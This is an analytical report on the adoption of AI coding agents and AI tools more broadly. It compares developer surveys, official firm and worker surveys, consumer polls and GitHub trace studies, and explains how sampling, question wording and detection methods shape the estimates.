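JetBrains counts people as professional developers if they write code in one of six kinds of job, and about 90% of its sample are ordinary programmers. Its weekly figure covers agents that run on the developer's own machine or in the cloud. The company set quotas by region and then weighted the answers. For example, if a region has 10% of the world's developers but supplies 20% of the responses, each of its responses counts half.

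JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) describes the survey methods used a year earlier. The company recruited respondents through advertisements on social networks, its own channels and links that respondents passed to colleagues. It used 34 criteria to exclude suspicious responses, such as those completed too quickly. It weighted the remaining responses by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. It still suspected that its customers were more willing to finish the questionnaire, which took 30 minutes on average, so it reduced their share by another tenth.

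None of these weights corrects for enthusiasm about AI, because nobody knows how many of the world's developers are enthusiasts. JetBrains tried to avoid the problem when it recruited respondents in January 2026. Its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) describes Instagram advertisements for a survey about work tools. The advertisements didn't mention AI, and most didn't mention JetBrains.

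If enthusiasm makes agent users *k* times as likely as other developers to respond to a survey, the odds of use in the sample are *k* times the true odds. Suppose the true share of developers who use agents weekly is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A survey would then find 90%, or 9 to 1, only if users were three times as likely to respond. If the true share were 50%, they would have to be nine times as likely, which is hard to believe for a survey about work tools in general.

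Respondents to the same survey also estimated what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", what percentage they wrote with some AI help, and what percentage they wrote with none. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112% because people chose from ranges and the company used the midpoints. If the averages are scaled down to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

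The company sorted developers into three groups by how they write code. The last column below multiplies each group's size by its average.

| Group | Share of developers | Share of their code that agents write | Contribution to the overall 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 26 points |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 19 points |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 2 points |

If all developers produce the same amount of code, fewer than a third of them account for more than half of what agents write. About 22% of developers leave over 80% of their code to agents. That share is 32 to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea but around 16% in Europe and the UK, so Europeans hand over less, though not necessarily because they lack access. Respondents estimated how much of their code agents write from memory, since few developers count their lines. A later section compares survey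 answers with traces in public code.

JetBrains published its full annual report on 27 November. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, gives the sample size as 28,945 developers and reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. That figure includes chatbots and autocomplete, so it doesn't mean that agent use rose from 90% to 96% over the autumn. The brief also reports that organisation-level adoption was markedly higher in small firms than in large ones.

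One likely reason is that a large company may want a security review before its developers use an agent, while a developer in a firm of five can usually buy a subscription without one. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 28% of respondents agreed that strict company rules kept them from using agent tools. But large firms do buy AI. JetBrains found that in January, 40% of developers in companies with over 5,000 employees used GitHub Copilot at work, against 29% of all developers. Many developers at these companies may have had the older product.

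### Stack Overflow's series

Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools in 2023, when 44% of respondents used them. The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The site added a question about agents in 2025 and repeated it in April 2026 in a smaller survey of 1,100 people, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

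| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| All users | 31% | 59% |

Daily use accounts for 23 of the 28 percentage points of growth. In the same comparison, the share of people who use no AI of any kind rises from 14% to 21%, which would be surprising. The comparison seems to have swapped the labels for two groups in the 2025 results, the 14% who used AI only for autocomplete and the 38% who had no plans to use agents.

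Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the annual survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The 2026 results are difficult to add to the series from earlier years because the question about AI use changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask whether people used AI tools in their "development process". It now asks about AI tools or agents in their role at work, and respondents tick each kind they use. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession.

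Some of the 2026 headlines need careful reading for similar reasons. The results site reports that 87% of respondents trust AI's output to some degree, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 2025 survey asked people to rate how much they trusted its accuracy, while the 2026 survey offered the answer "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which 48% chose. Many people who distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that answer without changing their minds.

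The site also reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) appears to give the same numbers, but as shares of daily AI users. Even the "all respondents" group may be mostly AI users. Of the 14,304 who answered the question about trust, only 74 chose the option for people who were unsure or didn't use AI. A year earlier, more than a fifth of respondents were non-users, so most non-users in 2026 probably skipped the question or never saw it.

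The mix of respondents also changed. The number of responses fell by more than a third in a year, from about 49,000 in 2025, and the share of respondents working in one-person firms rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow suggests that agents may have encouraged people to work for themselves, but employees may also have become less likely to respond.

### An adoption lag for Claude Code

Claude Code is a good product for estimating an adoption lag because JetBrains has asked about its use at work in four surveys. The months below run from the February 2025 preview to the middle of each survey. JetBrains reports that January's 18% was 1.5 times September's figure, so September's was about 12%.

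| Survey | Months since preview | Developers using Claude Code at work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 3 | 3% |
| September 2025 | 7 | 12% |
| January 2026 | 11 | 18% |
| May–July 2026 | 16 | 39% |

Use rose from 18% in the January survey to 39% in the survey five months later. The first 7 points of that 21-point rise brought it to 25%, which would have taken a third of the time, or 1.7 months, if growth was steady. The lag to 25% of developers is therefore about 13 months. The same method gives a lag of about six months to 10%.

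The estimate is fairly robust. If every survey overstated use by a quarter, the true figures would be 14.4% in January and 31.2% in the summer, and the lag to 25% would be about 14 months instead of 13. What the lag measures is less clear. The product that 39% of developers used in 2026 could do far more than the one Anthropic previewed, so many of them were responding to abilities only months old. Developers who chose Codex instead count here as non-users. Codex rose from 3% to 16% between January and the summer, while Copilot fell to 21% and Cursor fell from 18% to 12%, so part of Claude Code's growth came from people who already used AI tools.

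The survey waves are also relevant to the choice between epidemic and threshold models. Between spring 2025 and January 2026, the share of developers who had heard of Claude Code nearly doubled, from 31% to 57%, while the share using it rose sixfold. Among those who had heard of it, use rose from about 10% to 32%. Greater awareness therefore explains the smaller part of the growth in use. The rest could come from improvements to the product or from developers hearing about their colleagues' results, which awareness figures don't measure.

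Under Young's test, a rising percentage growth rate is evidence against pure contagion. Use grew by about 11% a month from September to January and by 17% a month from then to the summer. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the autumn and winter figures come from one JetBrains survey and the summer figure from another, and each survey recruited its own respondents. If the true January figure had been just over 20% instead of 18%, the growth rate would not have risen.

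### Who answers, and what they count as an agent

Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data notes, and it asked them to share the survey link. This recruitment method used to overrepresent keen programmers. It may now overrepresent people who use AI less, because developers who ask a chatbot their questions have less reason to visit the site. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions.

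A survey that advertises AI as its subject has the opposite problem. The State of Web Dev AI survey had 7,258 respondents in 2026, and its organisers warned that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill it in (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

Many of these surveys come from companies with something to sell, which doesn't necessarily make their numbers false. JetBrains, for example, reported only 9% use of its own AI products, far behind Claude Code. A sponsor has more influence over the choice of questions and headline results. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, announced that 72% of developers who had tried AI coding tools used them every day, and that verification was the new bottleneck. That percentage excludes developers who never tried the tools, but counts those who gave up on them as not using them daily.

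"Agent" is the most ambiguous term in these surveys. Stack Overflow's 2025 question defined agents as autonomous software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". Under that definition, a developer who approves each of Claude Code's edits could honestly say that they do or don't use agents. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

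*Survey Questions*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, separates an agent mode, in which AI works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight, from a collaborative mode, in which a person uses AI to make broad, coordinated changes. The same developer would probably choose the collaborative mode, yet JetBrains would count her as using a local agent.

Loose definitions can also push figures up. JetBrains gives summer figures for seven tools, which add up to 110 uses per 100 developers. If 90 of those developers use agents weekly, that is about 1.2 tools each, and some of this use is of Copilot or Cursor, which also offer autocomplete. The 90% figure is possible, especially if many people use products outside the list, but some of those developers may well have counted autocomplete or a chatbot as an agent.

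### Atlassian's fall in time saved

Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, reported in 2026 that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week had fallen from 68% to 26%. The drop is odd because agents got much better that year and developers used them more.

New AI users probably explain only part of the fall from 68% to 26% in the share saving ten hours. If the question covers only people who use AI, and none of the newcomers saves ten hours, the number of users would have to grow 2.6-fold to produce that fall. But 79% of Stack Overflow's respondents already used AI tools in 2025. From a similar starting point, the number could grow at most 1.27-fold, which would lower the share only to 54%.

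A change in recruiting could have a larger effect, but it would have to be drastic. If 80% of enthusiasts and 20% of everyone else save ten hours, enthusiasts would have to fall from 80% to 10% of the sample.

The 68% looks harder to explain than the 26%. Ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week, and a developer who saves that much would surely say that AI has changed how she works to a great extent. In 2025 only 16% of Stack Overflow's respondents chose that answer, or about 21% of those who used AI. To estimate the hours saved, developers have to imagine how long their week's work would have taken without AI, and one who has used agents for a year may compare herself with last year instead. The fall is therefore poor evidence that agents save less time than they did. The report later covers experiments that measure the time directly.

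### Matching the thresholds

The surveys disagree much less when their figures measure the same thing. The research firm SlashData found that 88% of professional developers used AI in some way at the start of 2026, close to JetBrains's 90%. Stack Overflow's 73% for daily use counts only people who use coding assistants or agents, while JetBrains's 68% is a share of all the developers it surveyed. Dividing that 68% by the 90% who use AI gives 76%, on nearly the same basis as Stack Overflow's figure.

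In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents, and 66% named Claude Code as an agent of choice. If the second figure is a share of agent users, about 44% of AI users used Claude Code. That would be 39 to 42% of all developers if 90 to 96% of developers use AI, as JetBrains found.

| Measure | Other survey, adjusted where needed | JetBrains |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI, early 2026 | 88% (SlashData) | 90% |
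| Daily use, among users of agents or assistants | 73% (Stack Overflow) | 76% |
| Claude Code, all developers | 39–42% (Stack Overflow) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot, all developers | 35–37% (Stack Overflow) | 21% |
| Agents at least weekly, all respondents | 50% (Stack Overflow) | 90% |

The gap for Copilot may be partly geographical, since Copilot is better known in Europe and the United States than elsewhere. JetBrains weights its sample to match the world's developers, including China's, while Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) warned that some users in China might have trouble because of local restrictions.

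The gap in weekly agent use is harder to explain. Restricting Stack Overflow's April sample to full-stack developers, its largest group, raises the figure only from 50% to 51%. Another 16% of all respondents used AI that they didn't consider autonomous. If all of them used it weekly and JetBrains would have counted them as agent users, the figure would be 66%. Weekly use in Stack Overflow's surveys had been growing by about 2.5 points a month, so the two months between its April survey and JetBrains' survey might add another 5 points. The total would then be 71%, still 19 points below JetBrains' figure.

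Selection could account for the rest if agent users were about twice as likely as other developers to answer the JetBrains survey and half as likely to answer Stack Overflow's. The true share of developers using agents in mid-2026 would then be a little over 80%. There is some evidence for the Stack Overflow half of this assumption, since 21% of its April sample used no AI at all, about twice the share that SlashData and JetBrains found a few months earlier.

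## Surveys of firms, other workers and consumers

If a little over 80% of professional developers use coding agents every week, the rest of the economy is far behind. About a quarter of American firms use any kind of AI. A third of American employees use it at least a few times a week, mostly for writing and research. Few people outside programming seem to give an agent a whole task to complete.

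### Official surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so a given business answers every twelve weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the new wording. A furniture maker whose marketing staff write emails with a chatbot could honestly have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

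On the new question, AI use among all firms with employees rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table of Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That rise of about 7 percentage points took almost 11 months, while use of Claude Code alone rose 21 points among developers in five months.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and added that this was the new name for AI. In the next two rounds, 24.2% and 25.0% of firms answered yes, so the change doesn't seem to have deterred many users from doing so. It may have confused other firms. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms unsure whether they use it rose to 13.9%, though nobody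 has established that the new name was the cause.

Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Six months after those surveys, actual use was slightly higher, at about 21% to 25%. Firms' plans therefore look like a reasonable short-range forecast, at least of whether they will use AI at all.

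AI use is highest in large firms but doesn't rise steadily with firm size. Averaged over the six rounds to early October, it was 40.7% in firms with 250 or more employees, 21.1% in firms with five to nine, and 23.3% in firms with one to four. The owner of a very small firm can start using a tool immediately.

Using AI somewhere in the business is a low threshold for counting a firm as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on extra questions the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52%, while 41% used it in IT. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said the business itself used it. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI but the firm didn't count itself as a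 user.

Official surveys in other countries also show limited use of AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Of the firms using AI, 10% said they used it extensively, which is 3.5% of all firms that size. Large language models, which coding agents run on, were used by 18% of firms. Use was 58% in information and communication but 13% in construction.

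In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. In Canada, 52.7% of firms had no plans to use AI, although planned use had more than doubled since 2024, according to Statistics Canada figures reported in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

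These surveys are a poor basis for ranking countries because their questions differ. Large British firms report more AI use than large American ones, 49% against 40.7%, and the same is true of the smallest firms. Among workers, though, Americans are ahead, with 43% using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs in early 2026, against 36% in Britain. The American survey of firms asks only about the last two weeks, while the British one probably gives firms a list of technologies that reminds them of what they use. Wording also matters within one country. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found 35% of Swedish firms using AI in 2025, while *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites a European survey in which only 9% of Swedish firms used it for production.

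### Why firms, workers and executives give different answers

Federal Reserve staff compared three American surveys from late 2025. According to TechInformed's summary, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be true because firms differ in size and not everyone at an adopting firm uses AI. For example, if a town has nine shops with five workers each and a hospital with 455, and only the hospital adopts AI, then 10% of the town's employers use AI but 91% of its workers have an employer that does. If 100 of the hospital's staff use it, that is 20% of the town's workers.

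Counting by employees instead of by firms raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, so firm size explains only part of the gap with the 78% figure. The 78% comes from executives, who may count a pilot project in one department as AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, and that more than two thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

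The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That is about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they used one, though payment should be a stricter test than use. The payment figure comes from Ramp, which supplies corporate cards. A few firms surely pay for tools they don't use, but hardly half of those that pay. More likely, Ramp's customers adopt new technology earlier than most firms, a concern Epoch AI also raised about these data.

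### Workers

Bick, Blandin and David Deming run the most useful series on American workers, because they have asked a nationally representative online sample the same question every quarter since 2024. They ask employed adults aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The first row of the table comes from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the other two come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which covers the same survey.

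| Measure | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Existing users are using AI more heavily, as the blog concludes, but the increase is small. If people who used AI in a given week work average hours, it helped them in 14.5% of those hours in 2024 and 16.1% in 2026, or about 5.8 and 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. That is an increase of about 11% per user, while the number of weekly users grew by 39%.

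Among workers in general, then, growth in AI use still comes mainly from new users, whereas few developers are left to adopt it. But hours are a crude measure of use. An agent working through a folder of contracts may process more text in an hour than its owner's chatbot does in a month, and the survey would count both as time in which AI helped.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a randomly recruited panel, reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. The technology figure covers AI of every kind, and technology companies employ many people who don't write code.

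Employers seem to have a strong influence on whether workers use AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found that adoption within and across countries is closely linked to whether firms encourage workers to use AI, although the make-up of the workforce and of firms also explains an important part of the differences. Hiring Lab also found a strong correlation between adoption and employer encouragement in its survey of several countries. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, the 36% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as the others to use it at least a few times a week.

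If managers' support explained all of that difference, and every manager in those organisations became equally supportive, frequent use there would rise by about a third. This estimate is probably too high, because managers are more likely to encourage AI where it already suits the work. Encouragement could bring in many more users, but it wouldn't bring use in the average office close to that among developers.

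Many workers use AI without encouragement from their employers. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) describes a poll of American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Of those who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said that their job provided a chatbot. Another 18% weren't sure, so the gap could be smaller. Workers can draft an email with a free chatbot on their phones, but they usually need permission to use an agent that reads their company's files and acts in its systems.

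### Consumers, free and paid

Use at home has spread further than use at work. By spring 2026, 61.8% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, up from 44.6% in summer 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The threshold is low, since someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month can count as a user.

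Weekly use is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's poll, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. But in a Blue Rose Research poll in November 2025, only 38.9% of American adults said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more, slightly above the 36.5% in early summer. Epoch AI asked about particular services, such as ChatGPT (35% of registered voters) and Google's Gemini (24%). People may remember more when they see a name, and some will have used a tool last week that they don't use every week. Estimates of weekly use could therefore be off by almost 20 points even if the sampling is sound.

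Most of these people use AI as a better search engine. In the poll, about 58% of AI users had used it to look up information in the past week, 32% to get help with writing, and 18% for technical tasks. Epoch AI concludes that most consumers don't use it as an agent that completes jobs from start to finish.

In its first review of adoption, from July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 95% of ChatGPT users were on the free tier that April. Its table of press reports lists 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. The number of paying users more than tripled, but their share fell from 5.5% to 4%. The second review lists 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users in August, which puts the paying share at about 4.4%. These figures are more than a year old, and the share may well have changed.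 They also leave out people whose employers pay.

The free tier also widens the gap between capability and use. At the time of Epoch AI's first review, free users mostly got weaker models or tightly limited access to the best ones. Someone who tried ChatGPT for a difficult task in 2025 and gave up may never have seen what the best model could do.

The table compares the different thresholds. The last row is only a rough stand-in for giving an agent a multi-step job, since the large official surveys ask about AI in general. The data in that row also predate Cowork.

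| Threshold | Share | Group and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at all | 62% | US adults aged 18–64, spring 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% | US employees, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Uses AI at work daily | 16% | US employees, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Pays for ChatGPT | about 4% | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, summer 2025 | Epoch AI |
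| Has used AI instead of hiring someone | 4.5% | US adults, June 2025 | USAFacts |

In the household survey behind the last row, 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The share was 40.2% in households with incomes under $25,000 and 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more. It was 29.6% among people who hadn't finished high school and 46.1% among those who stopped with a high school diploma. Richer households tend to have more people who could have used AI, which would exaggerate the income gap a little. Still, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a regression analysis of Census household data on 7,209 adults, found that use rises strongly with education and income and falls with age.

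In Epoch AI's poll, about 34% of people aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. Differences between jobs were smaller than one might expect. About 35% of office workers said they had used AI for work, compared with 26% of people in manual jobs that don't involve customers. A chatbot is useful to almost anyone with a question. Occupations differ more in daily use.

### From code to office work

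Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is the clearest attempt so far to take agents beyond programmers. According to Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". This does not necessarily mean that office workers are now taking up agents faster than programmers did.

The comparison doesn't account for how many people each product could reach. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, judging by what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, according to Rijo, more than thirty times the earlier pace. Revenue doesn't measure the number of customers, but Cowork clearly started with a much larger audience.

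Suppose Claude Code had launched to 100,000 customers and 5% of them had taken it up after nine months, giving it 5,000 users. If Cowork had launched to 2 million customers and 1% had taken it up, it would have 20,000 users, four times as many, even though each customer was only a fifth as likely to use it.

The prospectus appeared about nine months after Cowork's release. Nine months after its own release, Claude Code had reached roughly 15% of professional developers, judging by the JetBrains surveys before and after that point. Office workers greatly outnumber developers, so Cowork could have more users than Claude Code had then and still have reached a much smaller share of its intended users.

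Cowork also had other advantages at launch. Claude Code began as a limited preview in a terminal, while Cowork hides the code, and by 2026 many office workers had used a chatbot for years. These would be reasons for faster diffusion, and the prospectus's sentence is consistent with them, but a larger customer base is enough to explain it. Comparing the share of customers with access who used each product weekly, nine months after release, would show whether Cowork spread faster.

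The company's non-coding enterprise users spend an average of less than $75 a month, which suggests that many of the new users still make limited use of the tools. Adopters of office agents will also become harder to count as Anthropic merges Cowork with its chat application, because the application's users will include people who only ask it simple questions.

### Why programmers came first

Amodei's explanation in the Cheeky Pint interview is mainly social. He argued that AI could already do far more in every field than people were using it for, and that programmers adopted it first because they are "socially and technically adjacent" to the people who build AI models and are used to trying new tools. A company of 10,000 or 100,000 people has set ways of working and takes time to change, even when its chief executive understands what AI could do. On this account, other occupations are following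 the same path as programmers, but more slowly.

That restates the epidemic theory of diffusion, which has some merit. Engineers at AI companies use their own coding agents all day, so they notice when an agent fails and can fix it. Few of them work as nurses or claims adjusters, so they are less likely to notice when an agent fails at those jobs. Amodei said that within two hours of a release, some programmer has tried thousands of things with it and people on social media have formed an opinion.

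But programming also suits agents for reasons unrelated to who programmers know. An agent can run tests on its own code. There is no equivalent for a legal memo, where a mistake may come to light only when the other side finds it. Accounts are somewhere in between, since the totals have to balance, but a ledger can balance with an expense in the wrong category. Amodei gives the example of a clinical study report, the write-up of a drug trial, which normally took about nine weeks. By his account, Claude wrote one in five minutes, and a person then needed a few days to check it. Checking now takes up nearly all of the remaining time, and a faster model can't shorten that much unless people also trust it more.

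Programmers work with code, error messages and instructions, which are all text that a language model can read, and they can easily undo a bad change. An office manager's work is spread over spreadsheets, meetings and websites, and she can't take back an email to a customer. Cowork can operate other applications, which helps with work that is spread out but doesn't make mistakes easier to undo. Much of the work in construction or nursing isn't done on a computer.

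Permission is another barrier, since many developers can install a program on their own machines but a bank clerk often can't. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of American employees said their organisation had integrated AI, and only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Developers face company restrictions too. This barrier is probably the easiest to remove, since an employer can do it by changing a policy.

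If checking is the main obstacle, the lag in other occupations won't close just because people there learn what agents can do. British firms' survey answers don't settle which explanation matters more. The ONS found earlier that their most common obstacle was difficulty identifying a use for AI, which could mean that they haven't found one yet or that there isn't one.

Gallup's ranking of industries slightly supports the idea that the nature of the work explains differences in use. Finance and professional services have the highest daily use after technology, and bankers and consultants resemble programmers mainly in working with text and numbers on a computer.

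## Traces of agents in public code

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they interpret the word "agent". Agents also leave marks in the projects they work on, and researchers can count these marks in public code on GitHub. However, the counts measure projects and code changes instead of people, and developers can switch most of the marks off.

### How researchers detect agents

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) listed the traces each agent leaves by reading its documentation and inspecting projects likely to use it, a method they describe in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. The list behind their adoption study has 196 rules covering 63 tools.

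Many of the rules check for specific files. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. Such a file might explain how to run the project's tests or which coding style to follow. Developers often save it with the code so that their colleagues' agents can use it too. Other files hold settings, such as which actions an agent may take without permission.

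Agents also leave traces in commits. By default, Claude Code adds a line to each of its commits naming itself as co-author. Some agents can instead be identified by their pull requests, which they open from their own GitHub account, with a label, or from a branch (a separate line of work on the code) whose name starts with a prefix such as "codex/".

A researcher who relied on only one kind of trace would badly misjudge how much each agent is used relative to the others. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub and found 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's co-author address and only about 300 with Codex's. When they searched for branch names, they found 2.1 million pull requests for Codex and about 21,000 for Claude Code.

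| Trace | What it misses | What it wrongly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and settings files | Developers who keep these files elsewhere or never write any | Projects where someone added a file and then stopped using the agent |
| Co-author lines on commits | Agents that don't sign, and developers who switch signing off or commit the code themselves | Small automatic fixes by code-review tools |
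| Agent accounts, branches and labels on pull requests | Work that goes into a project without a pull request | A person's own commits within an agent's pull request |

False alarms are rare. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that their rules had flagged. They found eight commits and one pull request that the rules had plainly flagged by mistake, and some borderline cases, mostly involving code review. They had already dropped the rule for files named CONVENTIONS.md, a name recommended for the agent Aider, because many projects use it for advice to human programmers.

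Missed agents are a much bigger problem, and checking flagged examples can't show how many there are. Of the projects with agent files, 39% had no detectable agent commits. Some of their developers may never have used the agent after setting it up. Others hid their use of it, and some instruction files tell the agent never to sign its work.

### AI-written code before agents

Autocomplete leaves none of these traces, because the developer accepts a suggestion and saves the code under her own name. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from the code itself, and ran it on GitHub commits up to the end of 2024. They estimated that by that December AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions submitted by American contributors, compared with 24% in Germany,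 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

AI was already writing a good share of American Python code when people were still accepting suggestions and pasting from chatbots. Almost none of that AI-written code can have come from agents, because Robbes and colleagues found extremely little agent use when they included 2024 in early runs of their analysis.

Since then, agents have started writing entire code changes, and the ranking of countries may have changed too. In JetBrains' January 2026 survey, about a third of Chinese developers had agents write over 80% of their code, twice the European share. JetBrains' respondents are a different group from Python contributors on GitHub, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the 2024 estimate would also require updating the classifier, because newer models write differently.

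### Established projects

For their main study, Robbes and colleagues started from a database of public GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. They kept projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and a commit in the previous three months, and left out copies of other projects. About 130,000 of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects passed, and the researchers could analyse 128,018 of them. They drew the sample on 29 August 2025, so it includes no projects created after that date.

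By 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% of these projects had adopted agents. The lower figure counts projects with visible traces of agents. Of those, 15,467 had agent files or instructions to keep such files out of the shared code, and the other 12,951 had only agent commits or pull requests.

The higher figure includes an estimate of undetected use. The commit rules detected 61% of the projects with agent files. If they also detected 61% of the adopters without files, there would be about 21,200 such adopters (12,951 ÷ 0.61), which would raise the total to 28.7%.

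Adoption could be higher than that, because developers who keep their agent files private may also be more likely to switch off signing. If the rules caught only 40% of adopters without files, the total would be about 37%. On the other hand, this measure counts any project with at least one trace since January 2025 as an adopter, even one with 5,000 human commits and a single commit signed by Claude.

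The estimate rose from 15–19% in mid-October 2025 to 26–33% in a repeat of the analysis in early April 2026. Additions to the list of rules could account for some of the rise, but a few well-known tools leave most of the traces.

The dates of projects' first traces show that adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and again in mid-May, around the launch of Codex. It slowed in the autumn, and an earlier version of the study noted hints of a slowdown. Adoption then rose sharply at the start of 2026, after companies released models that were better at long tasks and using tools. Imitation alone wouldn't produce such a sharp rise, so a threshold model fits better.

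Larger projects were more likely to adopt coding agents. Agent files appeared in 7% of the smallest tenth of projects by lines of code and 16% of the largest tenth. Among adopters, though, larger projects tended to have a smaller share of agent-assisted commits. In a project with dozens of contributors, one person using an agent is enough to leave a trace, even if nobody else uses one.

### New projects

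The companion paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), applies the same rules to 12,794 projects that began after the first sample was compiled. The oldest projects were about seven months old when the researchers examined them in early April 2026.

| Early April 2026 | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 12,794 | 127,670 |
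| Any agent trace (conservative estimate) | 72% | 26% |
| Allowing for hidden use (high estimate) | 76% | 33% |
| Over 20% of commits agent-assisted, among projects with agent files | 41% | 21% |
| Over 20% of commits agent-assisted, among all projects | about 25% | about 4% |

The paper's text applies the 41% to all the newer projects, but its tables show that the figure covers only those with agent files. The last row is a rough calculation from those tables and also includes projects with agent commits but no files. On this stricter measure, the gap between new and old projects is about six to one instead of under three to one.

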